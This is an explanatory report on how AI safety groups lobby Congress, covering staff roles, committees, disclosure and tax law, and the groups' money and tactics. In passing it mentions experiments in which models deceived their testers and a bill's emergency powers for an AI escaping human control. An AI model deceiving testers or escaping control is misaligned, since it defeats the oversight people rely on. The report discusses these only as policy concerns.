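# How AI safety groups lobby Congress: meetings, briefings and staff education

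## How congressional offices work and what counts as lobbying

Since 2023, a few small nonprofits have lobbied the United States Congress about catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Their staff and volunteers visit congressional offices, hold briefings and demonstrations, and ask members to support particular bills or speak publicly. They focus on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and superintelligence (AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from the groups themselves. Disclosure law provides a partial check on their accounts, and its extent depends on whom the groups talk to in Congress and what the law counts as lobbying.

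### Inside a member's office

Most visitors to Congress talk to staff rather than to its 535 voting members, 435 in the House and 100 in the Senate. *Capitol Hill staff 101*, a guide from the American Academy of Family Physicians, puts the average at 14 staffers for a representative and 30 for a senator. Many answer the phone, deal with the press or help constituents back home, so only a few in each office work on policy.

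The chief of staff runs the office, reports directly to the member and, according to the Gerontological Society of America, a scholarly society for research on ageing, usually weighs the political consequences of a proposal. Below the chief of staff, the legislative director supervises the policy staff and recommends positions on bills. Legislative assistants each cover a set of subjects, on which they do research, draft bills and advise the member. Legislative correspondents reply to constituents' letters and, according to *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication*, generally also handle a few legislative issues. Interns and fellows come last. A fellow is typically a professional on a temporary placement, often funded by an outside body. Titles vary widely. *Congressional Staff*, a study by Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, includes dozens of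 them, some of which clearly combine two jobs.

People from outside groups mostly meet mid-level and junior staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, is the best-known early account of these meetings. Orpheus, a pseudonymous researcher then working with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. Most were with legislative assistants and correspondents, and a few were with legislative directors. Rank is only a rough guide to influence. Members run their offices as they like, and an intern whom the legislative director trusts on a technical subject can have more influence than the title suggests.

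The average legislative staffer works on two to six issue areas every day, according to LegBranch's *New Report Congressional Brain Drain*, which summarises a survey of congressional staff. More than 65 per cent work at least 50 hours a week. Average tenure is 3.1 years, and 43 per cent of staff planned to leave by the end of the Congress then in session. The survey appeared in 2020, before AI became a regular subject in these offices, so the numbers may have changed. If average tenure is still close to three years, many of the staffers who heard about AI risk in mid-2023 have since left, and the groups have had to start again with their successors.

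### Why committees matter more than most offices

The congressional office that is easiest to visit rarely decides what happens to a bill. After a member introduces a bill, the chamber's presiding officer refers it to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject, normally on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, then decides whether to hold a hearing and whether to schedule a markup, the session at which committee members amend the bill and vote on sending it forward. Most bills get neither. Party leaders largely control which of the bills that get through committee reach a vote of the whole chamber.

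Advocates can try to get around a reluctant committee chair. In the House, 218 members can sign a petition to force a bill out of committee, but this rarely works. It is more common to attach the measure to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. The armed services committees write the NDAA, so advocates who take this route have to persuade those committees instead.

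AI makes this harder because no committee has AI as its subject. Bills on chip exports, frontier model testing and military uses of AI may each go to a different committee. A bill that touches several subjects can go to more than one committee, and any of them can stall it.

Committees also have staff, separate from the members' personal staff. According to the AAFP, House committees average 68 staffers and Senate committees average 46. It describes them as specialists who work only on policy within the committee's jurisdiction. A legislative assistant in a personal office might handle AI along with health care and agriculture, while a committee counsel may spend months on the text of one bill.

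A visitor who takes whichever meetings are easiest to get may end up in offices with little influence. Chairs, senior minority members and party leaders get the most requests for their time. Ordinary members who don't sit on the relevant committee get fewer, so their staff can give visitors more time. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is for AI, but Orpheus's method shows how it could arise. Orpheus sent a mass email to technology staffers, then met with those who replied. About a tenth of the offices had a member who was thinking of introducing legislation or playing a core part in someone else's. Most of the rest had no capacity or wish to lead.

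Those other meetings can still be useful. Any member can introduce a bill, and a junior member may sit on the relevant committee, where a bill usually needs someone to press the chair to take it up. Visitors need to know which kind of office they met with.

### What the disclosure law counts

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires organisations above certain thresholds to register their lobbyists and report on their lobbying every quarter. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), written jointly by the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, explains how these two officials, who receive the reports, interpret the law. They cannot enforce it, which is the responsibility of the US Attorney for the District of Columbia.

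A lobbying contact is an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about matters such as the drafting, amendment or passage of federal legislation. Covered officials in Congress include every member and everyone who works for a member, a committee or the leadership, as well as people who function as employees but are not on the payroll. A conversation about a bill therefore counts whether it is with a fellow or a senator. A request for a meeting is not in itself a contact, but time spent arranging the meeting counts as lobbying activity if the meeting is for lobbying.

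A person becomes a lobbyist under the Act only by meeting three conditions together:

- a client or employer pays the person for the work;
- the work includes more than one lobbying contact;
- lobbying activities, including research and preparation meant for use in contacts, take up at least 20 per cent of the person's time for that client over any three-month period.

Whether a group must register also depends on how much money is involved. An organisation that employs a lobbyist must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register for a client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. These thresholds took effect on 1 January 2025 and are adjusted every four years in line with the consumer price index. Registration is due within 45 days of the duty arising.

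The conditions exclude some people who do lobbying work. The Clerk describes a law firm in which one lawyer spends 15 per cent of her time for a client on lobbying, including some contacts, while a colleague spends 25 per cent but makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client even if the fees exceed the threshold. A small AI safety group could lawfully avoid registering in the same way if it spread its visits thinly across several researchers. Unpaid volunteers who visit their own representatives do not count as lobbyists either.

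An organisation that does register enters a cycle of paperwork. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, by Congress's audit office, sets out the sequence: a registration form (LD-1), a quarterly activity report (LD-2) and a separate report on political and related contributions (LD-203), which is due twice a year. The quarterly report is the one that says something about the lobbying itself. In it the registrant must give:

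- the general subject areas and the specific issues, with bill numbers where there are any;
- the names of the lobbyists who were active in each area, and any senior or congressional post that a newly listed lobbyist held in the previous 20 years;
- the chambers of Congress and the federal agencies that the lobbyists contacted;
- any interest that a foreign entity has in the issues;
- a good-faith estimate of the money involved, rounded to the nearest $10,000 once it reaches $5,000.

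### One filing, read closely

For example, the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group concerned with loss of control over advanced AI, is both the registrant and the client in its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter, signed on 20 April. The registrant files the report, and the client is the body whose interests the lobbyists represent. The LDA treats an organisation with lobbyists on its own staff as its own client.

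The AI Policy Network sorted its work under four headings: defence, trade, budget and science. Under three of them it wrote that it had lobbied on "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". It also listed bills, including the AI Risk Evaluation Act and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act under science and the Chip Security Act under trade. Under budget it listed federal funding for research on AI alignment and control, and for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office for AI testing and standards. All six lobbyists on the form had worked in Congress, including Chris Stewart, who was a congressman for ten years. The group's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, signed on 15 July, added the House and Senate versions of the NDAA and a second former congressman.

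Every page of both reports lists the US Senate and the US House of Representatives as the bodies contacted. The Clerk tells registrants to select the most specific federal agency possible, but for Congress the law requires only the chamber. The entry doesn't show whom the lobbyists met, for how long, or how many times, so no one can use these reports to check a group's published count of its meetings.

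An outside firm files as the registrant and names the group it represents as its client. Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) names the AI Policy Network as the client, and its issue description includes the same words about uncontrolled superintelligence. The firm then reports the income it receives, and the client includes the same payment in its own expenses, so adding the two totals counts that money twice.

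Skyline Capitol named Stewart and two colleagues as its lobbyists in April 2025. A year later, the same three were among the six listed in the AI Policy Network's own reports. Under the guidance, an organisation should list only its in-house lobbyists. The three may have since taken a post with the group, or the group may have listed more people than it needed to. The number of names on such a form is therefore not a reliable count of staff.

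### Charities, advocacy groups and the tax code

Tax law has its own rules on lobbying, and for many nonprofits these are the ones that shape what their people say in a meeting. Donors to a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of the charity's activities. The code does not define "substantial", so most charities can opt instead for a spending test under section 501(h). This allows a charity to spend on lobbying up to 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of its annual spending on its charitable purposes, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the remainder, with a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year on those purposes could thus spend $250,000 on lobbying ($100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000). No more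 than a quarter of the allowance may go on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators. A charity that overspends owes a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and one that does so persistently can lose its tax exemption.

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit as long as the lobbying serves its social welfare purpose. Its donors generally get no charitable deduction, which makes it harder to raise money.

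Some groups therefore run both a 501(c)(4) and a 501(c)(3). The AI Policy Network is a 501(c)(4). Its chief operating officer, Jeffrey Starr, writes in *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying* that it educates federal lawmakers about advanced AI and its extreme risks, and lobbies for policies such as data-centre security and transparency rules. Its sister organisation, the AI Policy Institute, is a 501(c)(3). The institute's appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*, describes the educational work in almost identical words but lists media work and opinion polls instead of lobbying. The two organisations have the same executive director and Starr is chief operating officer of both, so a congressional staffer could easily meet the same person on behalf of each.

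The Treasury regulations for charities that choose the spending test define direct lobbying fairly narrowly. A communication with a legislator or staffer counts if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. Specific legislation covers bills already introduced and specific proposals that the charity supports or opposes.

Suppose a researcher from a 501(c)(3) spends 30 minutes with a senator's legislative assistant. She explains how companies train frontier models, describes experiments in which models deceived their testers, sets out several things governments could do, with the drawbacks of each, and answers questions. For tax purposes this is education, even if the staffer comes away alarmed. The next day she gives the same talk in another office, but in the last minute she adds that she hopes the senator will cosponsor the AI Risk Evaluation Act. That meeting is lobbying,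 because she took a side on a specific bill. The charity must count the cost of every part of the talk on the same specific subject as the request, not just the final minute. Here that probably means most of the half hour and the preparation for it.

A meeting can easily turn into lobbying, for example if a staffer asks a charity's representative about a particular bill and she says it deserves support. The regulations exempt technical advice only when a committee or other governmental body has requested it in writing, so a question from one member's aide does not qualify. Many of the staffers Orpheus met wanted to know whether there was draft legislation. A charity that gives them a draft and recommends it is backing a specific proposal, so that is also lobbying. However, a charity can publish nonpartisan research that supports or opposes a bill without lobbying, provided that the research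 presents the facts fully and fairly and the charity does not circulate it only to people on one side.

The LDA defines lobbying differently from the tax rules. A communication about the formulation of legislation is enough to count as a lobbying contact, even if it cites no bill number and makes no request. The researcher's first talk, with its list of things governments could do, might therefore be education under the tax rules and a lobbying contact under the LDA. The Clerk considers whether the speaker is trying to influence the official and who the speaker is. Survey workers who read prepared questions to staffers are not lobbying, but a former chief of staff who calls her old boss on a client's behalf to ask about a bill's status presumably is.

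In its quarterly lobbying report, a registered charity may give the total it calculates for the tax authorities instead of one based on the LDA's definitions. The tax total includes grassroots and state-level lobbying, which the LDA leaves out, but it can omit talks that the tax rules class as education. Two groups that did the same work in the same offices could therefore lawfully report different amounts.

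## The groups: their staff, money and standing with offices

About ten organisations lobby Congress on catastrophic AI risk. Most have only a few people in Washington, and their requests range from a worldwide ban on superintelligence to more money for government testing. Their own websites and fundraising appeals are the main sources of information about their staff and work, though lobbying filings and newspaper investigations contain some facts the groups did not choose to publicise.

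### What each group asks for

ControlAI and PauseAI US make the most ambitious requests. ControlAI began in Britain and started work in Washington in mid-2025, under its US director, Connor Leahy. It wants a global ban on developing superintelligence. It does not support policies that it believes leave the risk of extinction in place, including moratoriums on AI data centres. PauseAI US wants an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. It is a 501(c)(3) charity with more than 50 local groups in 25 states. It works mainly through volunteers, whom it trains to call, write to and meet their own representatives.

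PauseAI US thinks it can be useful without winning the treaty, arguing that a plain demand for a pause makes more moderate safety rules easier to discuss. In the experience of Jason Green-Lowe, however, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) until it closed in 2025, talk of a ban or pause on superintelligence research quickly ended meetings, so CAIP asked for mandatory safety audits instead. Both could be right, since an office that rejects a pause may then find another group's audit bill reasonable by comparison, but neither group has shown that this happens.

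Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is closer to a conventional Washington lobby. According to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, it opened in late 2023 as a 501(c)(4), with former congressman Brad Carson as president. Much of its money came from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often prioritises AI risk. One was Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, among ARI's lobbyists. ARI wants Congress to regulate AI much as it regulates other industries. It also helped organise a letter in which 260 state lawmakers, split almost evenly between the parties, opposed a federal ban on state AI regulation.

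The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, coordinated a public letter in May 2023 warning of extinction from AI. Its 501(c)(4) arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, does the lobbying. In 2024 the Action Fund's head of government relations, Varun Krovi, described a deliberately soft approach in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. He offered to answer technical questions and thought this built trust because "you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill". By 2025 the Action Fund was concentrating on chip security, including ways to check where exported chips end up.

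Sneha Revanur founded Encode, the oldest of these groups, in July 2020, while she was in high school. It lists ten people, seven of them in Washington. Two of its lawyers, Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail, previously worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, so congressional staffers may well have met them when they represented that group. Encode works on present harms as well as catastrophic ones. It says it helped pass the Take It Down Act, which made deepfake pornography a federal crime, and a provision in the 2025 NDAA that requires positive human action by the President for any nuclear launch. Its biggest fight in Congress has been against attempts to block state AI laws. It helped pass three of those laws, in California, New York and Illinois.

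The AI Policy Network has lobbied since early 2024. Its filings list lobbyists who were aides to the Republicans Jason Chaffetz and Mike Gallagher and to the Democrats Nancy Pelosi and John Fetterman. Other groups are newer to lobbying or less open about it. The Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026) filed a lobbying report in January 2026, signed by its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser. Legis1, a website that summarises lobbying filings, names Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, among the organisations lobbying on AI governance in 2026.

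### CAIP, from four volunteers to ten staff

CAIP published more about its inner workings than any of the other groups, largely because it was running out of money. In May 2025 Green-Lowe wrote a long public appeal for donations, explaining what CAIP did, what it cost and who had refused to fund it. He was trying to save the organisation, so his claims about its influence need some caution. His staffing and budget figures are detailed, though, and some of them weakened his case.

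CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* lists Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. In that launch post, CAIP promised to turn policy ideas into legislative text and to tell policymakers openly that it was proposing them because of the risk of extinction. At the time, many organisations in the field preferred to develop ideas and build influence for later use.

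CAIP made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023. Shortly afterwards, much of the volunteer team left for other projects, and the group was short of people again. Green-Lowe took over as executive director but kept writing the group's model bill and reviewing other people's bills. He also did the recruiting and, until October 2024, wrote every funding application. The team didn't reach its full size of ten until January 2025. CAIP averaged about six full-time staff over its life.

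CAIP was slow to recruit staff because people with a record of caring about AI risk tended to be philosophers and computer scientists who did not know Congress, while experienced lobbyists had rarely thought about AI risk. It hired some of each and had them teach one another. Its political staff included Brian Waldrip, a former legislative director to a Republican congressman, and Kate Forscey, a former technology adviser to a Democratic congresswoman. Its policy staff included a former management consultant, who estimated what the group's proposals would cost companies, and a computer scientist, who worked out which AI models the proposals should cover.

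The main thing CAIP wanted from Congress was its model bill, the Responsible AI Act. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to pay for private safety audits. A small government office would check the audits and could block a system's release if it found one inadequate. The bill also had provisions on:

- security standards for the largest data centres, and reports from wholesalers who sell at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter;
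- lawsuits against developers, including private ones by groups of people with at least $1 billion in tangible damage;
- emergency powers for the government to act if an AI system was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

CAIP published the first version of its bill in April 2024. A year later it rewrote the bill to appeal to Republicans, giving more work to private auditors and less to officials.

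CAIP's two lobbyists had to take this bill, and everything else CAIP supported, to 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees, nearly 400 for each lobbyist. Green-Lowe insisted that CAIP needed its other staff too. When it had tried to do without an organiser or a policy expert, he wrote, offices asked which part of the public it represented and whom it had consulted about its legislation, and the lobbyists had no good answer.

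### Why CAIP ran out of money

CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month, to keep this team. Events took 3 per cent, office space 2 per cent and other administration 2 per cent. Nearly all the rest went on salaries and health insurance. CAIP had about $150,000 in the bank, enough to last until the end of May. Saving money by lowering pay would have been hard. When the group offered smaller salaries in 2024, the applicants "tended to have serious and obvious problems", according to Green-Lowe.

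A year earlier, money had been easy to raise, and several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that it took about 80 hours to find and recruit a new employee and one hour to raise the money for that person's annual salary, and he chose the size of the team on that basis. Funding fell by more than half in 2025.

He named eight funders who had turned CAIP down, including Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna finance. He wrote that none had shared any specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some told him that other projects looked more promising. Others no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, or had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money. The funders' reasons are public mainly through his account, so it is hard to tell how candid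 they were with him.

Green-Lowe thought they were wrong, and that the movement's donors systematically underfunded advocacy in favour of research. He later attributed this to the donors' staff. By his count, the biggest AI safety funders had almost four people with a research background for every one with political experience. This may be part of the reason, but the make-up of a foundation's staff changes slowly, so it can't easily explain why money was so easy to raise in 2024 and so hard in 2025.

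Other explanations fit the timing better. CAIP had hired quickly, and some of the recruits did not suit their jobs. Larsen, its first chief executive, had left early, which some donors may have taken as a bad sign for the project. Press coverage may also have mattered. In a reply to the appeal, a reader who worked in government relations said journalists had linked AI safety groups to their funders in a way that made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal lobbying, but did not know whether this had influenced anyone's decision.

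A lobbying group also has trouble proving its worth to donors. CAIP's best evidence was that three fairly senior offices had accepted its edits to their bills, but Green-Lowe could not name the offices without seriously breaching Washington etiquette. Donors who cannot check such claims have to rely on reputation and what their acquaintances say, which could explain both the quick donations of 2024 and the equally quick refusals that followed.

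Green-Lowe still had five possible sources of money. One donor had promised to support a new 501(c)(3) partner organisation, but the tax authorities had not yet approved the organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker in the field, would probably not pay anything out before September.

No rescue came, and Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last issue of the group's newsletter, that CAIP was shutting down for lack of funds and was "essentially closed for the foreseeable future". He had some hope that new donations would revive it. CAIP had existed for two years, less than the average tenure of the congressional staffers it was trying to win over. In their last normal week, its staff were finishing an estimate of what the model bill would cost and a report on AI agents for a panel in a House office building.

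### What the lobbying reports leave out

CAIP reported $77,591 of lobbying expenses for the first quarter of 2025, according to Legis1. That is roughly a fifth of the organisation's budget of $133,000 a month, or about $399,000 a quarter. The budget estimates costs from May onwards, not actual first-quarter spending, but the team was already complete by January, so the true share is probably similar.

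Of the other $321,000, about $28,000 would have gone on events, the office and administration. The remaining $290,000 or so paid people for work that the LDA mostly does not count. CAIP had staff who wrote research papers, a weekly newsletter and press articles, and an organiser who recruited student groups. Others raised money, kept the accounts or managed the team. The $77,591 may already include part of the policy staff's time, counted as preparation for meetings. CAIP's filings therefore covered only about a fifth of its spending. This was not because of a tax limit on lobbying, since CAIP was a 501(c)(4) and had no such limit.

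The official LDA database holds the reports for all the registered groups. Several websites compile the amounts, and they make mistakes. Legis1 credits Forscey with filings worth $531,720, more than the $483,720 it gives as CAIP's total since late 2023. The difference may come from work for another client or from an error. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* (2026) gives a total of about $420,000 for 2025, with $310,000 for in-house work and $110,000 for an outside firm. An automated check in April 2026 marked this as unverifiable because the supporting link led only to a search form. For Encode, Congress.wiki adds up three filings that involve an outside firm, THEGROUP DC.

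The companies' figures are also second-hand. CAIP itself published OpenAI's figures in *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, and AI Directory, a technology website, took Anthropic's from a New York Times report. All the amounts below are therefore approximate.

| Organisation | Period | Reported lobbying | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | First quarter of 2025 | $77,591 | Legis1 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2025 | About $420,000 | Longterm Wiki |
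| ARI | No date given | $2.1 million | Longterm Wiki |
| Encode | Three filings | $90,000 | Congress.wiki |
| OpenAI | 2023 | $380,000 | Center for AI Policy |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $1.13 million | Center for AI Policy |
| Anthropic | First quarter of 2025 | $360,000 | AI Directory |
| Anthropic | First quarter of 2026 | $1.6 million | AI Directory |

### The companies' lobbyists

Anthropic spent as much on lobbying in the first three months of 2026 as CAIP would have needed to operate for a whole year. Yet Anthropic is a small spender by technology industry standards. Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, according to Green-Lowe. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts all AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million, with Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet among the largest spenders. It also reports new highs for both OpenAI and Anthropic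 in early 2026.

*Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, a commentator's reply to critical press coverage of the safety groups, claims that the companies outspend them by at least 200 to one. That probably exaggerates the gap in 2025. At that ratio, the safety groups would have spent $650,000 against Bloomberg's $130 million, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund may have spent $420,000 by itself. If ARI's $2.1 million also belongs to a single year, the two groups together bring the ratio down to about 50 to one, which is still a very large gap. Any figure for "AI lobbying" depends on how the compiler treats a company that lobbies on AI, taxes and privacy at once, because quarterly lobbying reports give one total for all subjects.

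CAIP's two lobbyists were a tiny part of the total working on AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that more than 3,500 people lobbied on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists and more than six for every member of Congress. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted anyone whose filings mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles, data centres or a few related terms, so the total must include many people who listed AI as one subject among several, as well as the safety groups' own lobbyists.

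Industry lobbyists, like the safety groups, spend much of their time explaining the technology and offering to advise. The head lobbyist of the Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told ABC News that education was "the primary thing that we do". ABC also reported that most of these lobbyists wanted to persuade Washington that fears about AI were overblown and that the United States should not copy the European Union's AI law. Academics complained that members of Congress listened more readily to well-known companies than to impartial experts. The companies are also hard to replace as advisers because they know things about their own systems that no outside group can find out.

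Some companies set out specifically to counter the safety groups. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a Politico article, describes a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had earlier called for regulation and said that advanced AI "freaked" him out. By the time of the article, he was co-chair of the House AI Task Force and wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Lobbying may have influenced him, but he also had his own reasons to ask, as a legislator who has to write the law.

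AI companies also disagree with each other about policy. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to require licences for advanced AI development, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licences because they looked like "picking winners". A comparison of total spending counts both companies' money as if it supported the same position.

### How an office judges a group it does not know

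Money pays for more visits, but it does not ensure that an office takes the group seriously, and a first meeting does not show that it does. Green-Lowe observed that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior staffer, because offices would rather spend half an hour being polite than cause offence by refusing. He thought it a better sign when legislative directors and committee lawyers met with CAIP repeatedly or called to ask its opinion, and he said both happened routinely. No office has publicly confirmed this, although three quoted CAIP by name in press releases for bills it had endorsed.

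Staffers often asked CAIP in meetings what some other group thought of its proposal. Most offices want to back only bills that can pass, and that depends on who will oppose them. A lobbyist who has already spoken to the likely opponents can save the staffer some phone calls. CAIP therefore kept in touch with companies, open-source developers, academics, critics of AI's present harms, and copyright holders such as the record industry's trade association. CAIP and these groups sometimes signed each other's open letters. When they disagreed, CAIP could at least report the objection accurately and perhaps change the proposal to address it.

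Groups also show their support for bills publicly by endorsing them. In 2024 CAIP was the only organisation listed in support of a bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The bill would have provided $5 million to help laboratories check their customers. Green-Lowe was exasperated that nobody else had signed. He thought Congress would conclude from an empty list of endorsers that experts did not see the risk as important and that members could save their effort for something else.

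Offices also want to know whom the visitors represent. A trade association can point to its members and a company to its employees in the district, but an AI safety group has neither. CAIP tried to build a constituency of students. It brought 14 university teams to the Capitol in February 2025 and had a network of 25 colleges by May. It reasoned that an office could dismiss one student club as naive but would find 20 acting together harder to ignore. It was also trying to recruit social workers, teachers, psychologists and firefighters through their national associations for a day of action that autumn, but it closed before then.

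PauseAI US and ControlAI can show voter concern more directly, because they get constituents to contact their own members. This shows that some voters care, but not how many, since the constituents who make contact are people the groups have already persuaded. An opinion poll can cover everyone else, but respondents may not have thought about the subject before the pollster called. The groups have no equivalent of a union's membership list, so they can give an office only a rough estimate, at best, of how many voters in the district share their fears.

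### The argument over wealthy donors

The identity of the donors became a public issue in October 2023. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation, traced Open Philanthropy's spending on AI policy. Open Philanthropy had given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety and much larger sums to think tanks, and it paid for fellows in congressional offices. It also had close links to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. The same month, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that most of the well-funded AI policy groups that had recently appeared in the capital had links to effective altruism.

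Politico's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (February 2024) reported that CAIP and the Center for AI Safety had both registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, and that each had spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year. It noted that the groups drew money from organisations such as Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, which is backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

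The critics in these articles had two main complaints. One was that talk of catastrophe distracts Congress from harms that AI already causes. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on cataclysmic risk "speculative science fiction". The other complaint was that the proposed rules would help the donors' friends, because if AI development required a licence, large companies could afford one and small competitors might not be able to. This was a fair criticism of CAIP, whose proposals at the time included permits for "high-risk" AI systems.

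Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would burden only companies with vast resources and so give smaller firms an advantage. Whether they would depends on where a law sets the threshold. A start-up well below it would gain, but one that hoped to build its own frontier model would face the full cost of compliance with less money to meet it. Moskovitz said that he had invested in Anthropic to promote safety and would put any returns back into his philanthropic work. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, answered the first complaint by saying that AI's risks were still neglected and that development could outpace efforts to deal with them.

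Encode now tries to address questions about its funding in advance. It names several of its funders, including the Archewell Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of leading AI companies. This policy rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still allows money from foundations whose donors own shares in AI companies.

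Green-Lowe believed that CAIP had largely won the argument in the press. He wrote in 2025 that coverage had moved from suspicion of the movement's funders to discussion of its proposals, and that reporters now cast its advocates as "heroes". He did not support this with a systematic count of articles.

Some of CAIP's sympathisers distrusted the donors for the opposite reason. A reader of the appeal pointed out that many big funders of AI safety had investments in AI companies or close ties to people who did, and suspected that this made them reluctant to fund anything that might slow those companies down. People thus cited the same shareholdings to explain both why donors had funded CAIP and why they had stopped. The reader said they were not confident in the theory, and it doesn't fit Tallinn well, since he was an early investor in Anthropic and still gave money to groups that wanted to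 slow AI development, including CAIP.

Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. Its lobbying arm, Open Philanthropy Action Fund, appears in two lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026. Each report is for $110,000 and lists the same outside firm and the same four lobbyists. According to Legis1, neither lists a lobbying topic.

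## How a meeting is won and run

A lobbyist for an AI safety group has to get a busy stranger to reply, then explain an unfamiliar danger in half an hour or less and ask the office to act on it. Four advocates have described in some detail how they do this. Orpheus sent unsolicited emails to technology staffers in 2023. Green-Lowe and his team at CAIP went back to the same people every few months. PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, which the group credits to its organising director, Felix De Simone, is for first-time lobbyists. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) and the later *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describe García Martínez's meetings with British parliamentarians for ControlAI. All four advocates want more people to do this work, so they may make it sound easier than it is.

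### Choosing an office and a person

PauseAI's volunteers visit their own representative and two senators, and PauseAI asks them to check whether any of the three sits on a relevant committee. Its list of relevant committees includes homeland security, science and education in the House, and homeland security, commerce and health in the Senate. It leaves out the armed services committees, which matter to any group that lobbies on the NDAA.

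Paid lobbyists can visit any office but don't have time for all of them. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP had 30-minute meetings about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. CAIP counted 406 congressional meetings in just under two years, or 50 to 60 a quarter, so "most" must refer to a fairly short list of people, or to the last few months, when the team was at full size.

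Hearings and bills show which members are already active on AI. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic met with a House committee that had held several hearings on AI and national security, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Company lobbyists can use the same public information, so an office that looks promising to a safety group has probably heard from them too.

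The next step is to find the right person in the office. The American Physical Society's *Effective Meetings with Policymakers* advises callers to work out which broad subject their issue belongs to before asking for a staffer. AI could belong to several, so a visitor worried about engineered pathogens might do better with the staffer who handles health or defence than with the one who handles technology.

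Sometimes the right person to meet is a fellow, and an advocate who insists on someone more senior may miss the person analysing the bills. Wagstaff (2025), a computer scientist who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, spent a year in the Senate as one of six AI fellows. She analysed AI bills, developed ideas for new ones and met with constituents and companies to hear their concerns.

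In Britain, García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI, but found this slow and switched to writing to all parliamentarians. This approach suits ControlAI's British campaign, which collects public statements of support from as many politicians as possible. It is less useful to a group that needs to win over a particular committee.

### Getting a reply

Orpheus kept his email short. He described the Center for AI Safety in one or two bullet points and added that he was working on a response to a federal agency's request for comments on AI accountability. The last point probably helped, since it gave staffers a reason to talk to him that month. The number of replies impressed him, but he doubted he could have got so many meetings on any other subject. Staffers were eager to learn about AI, but few had had time.

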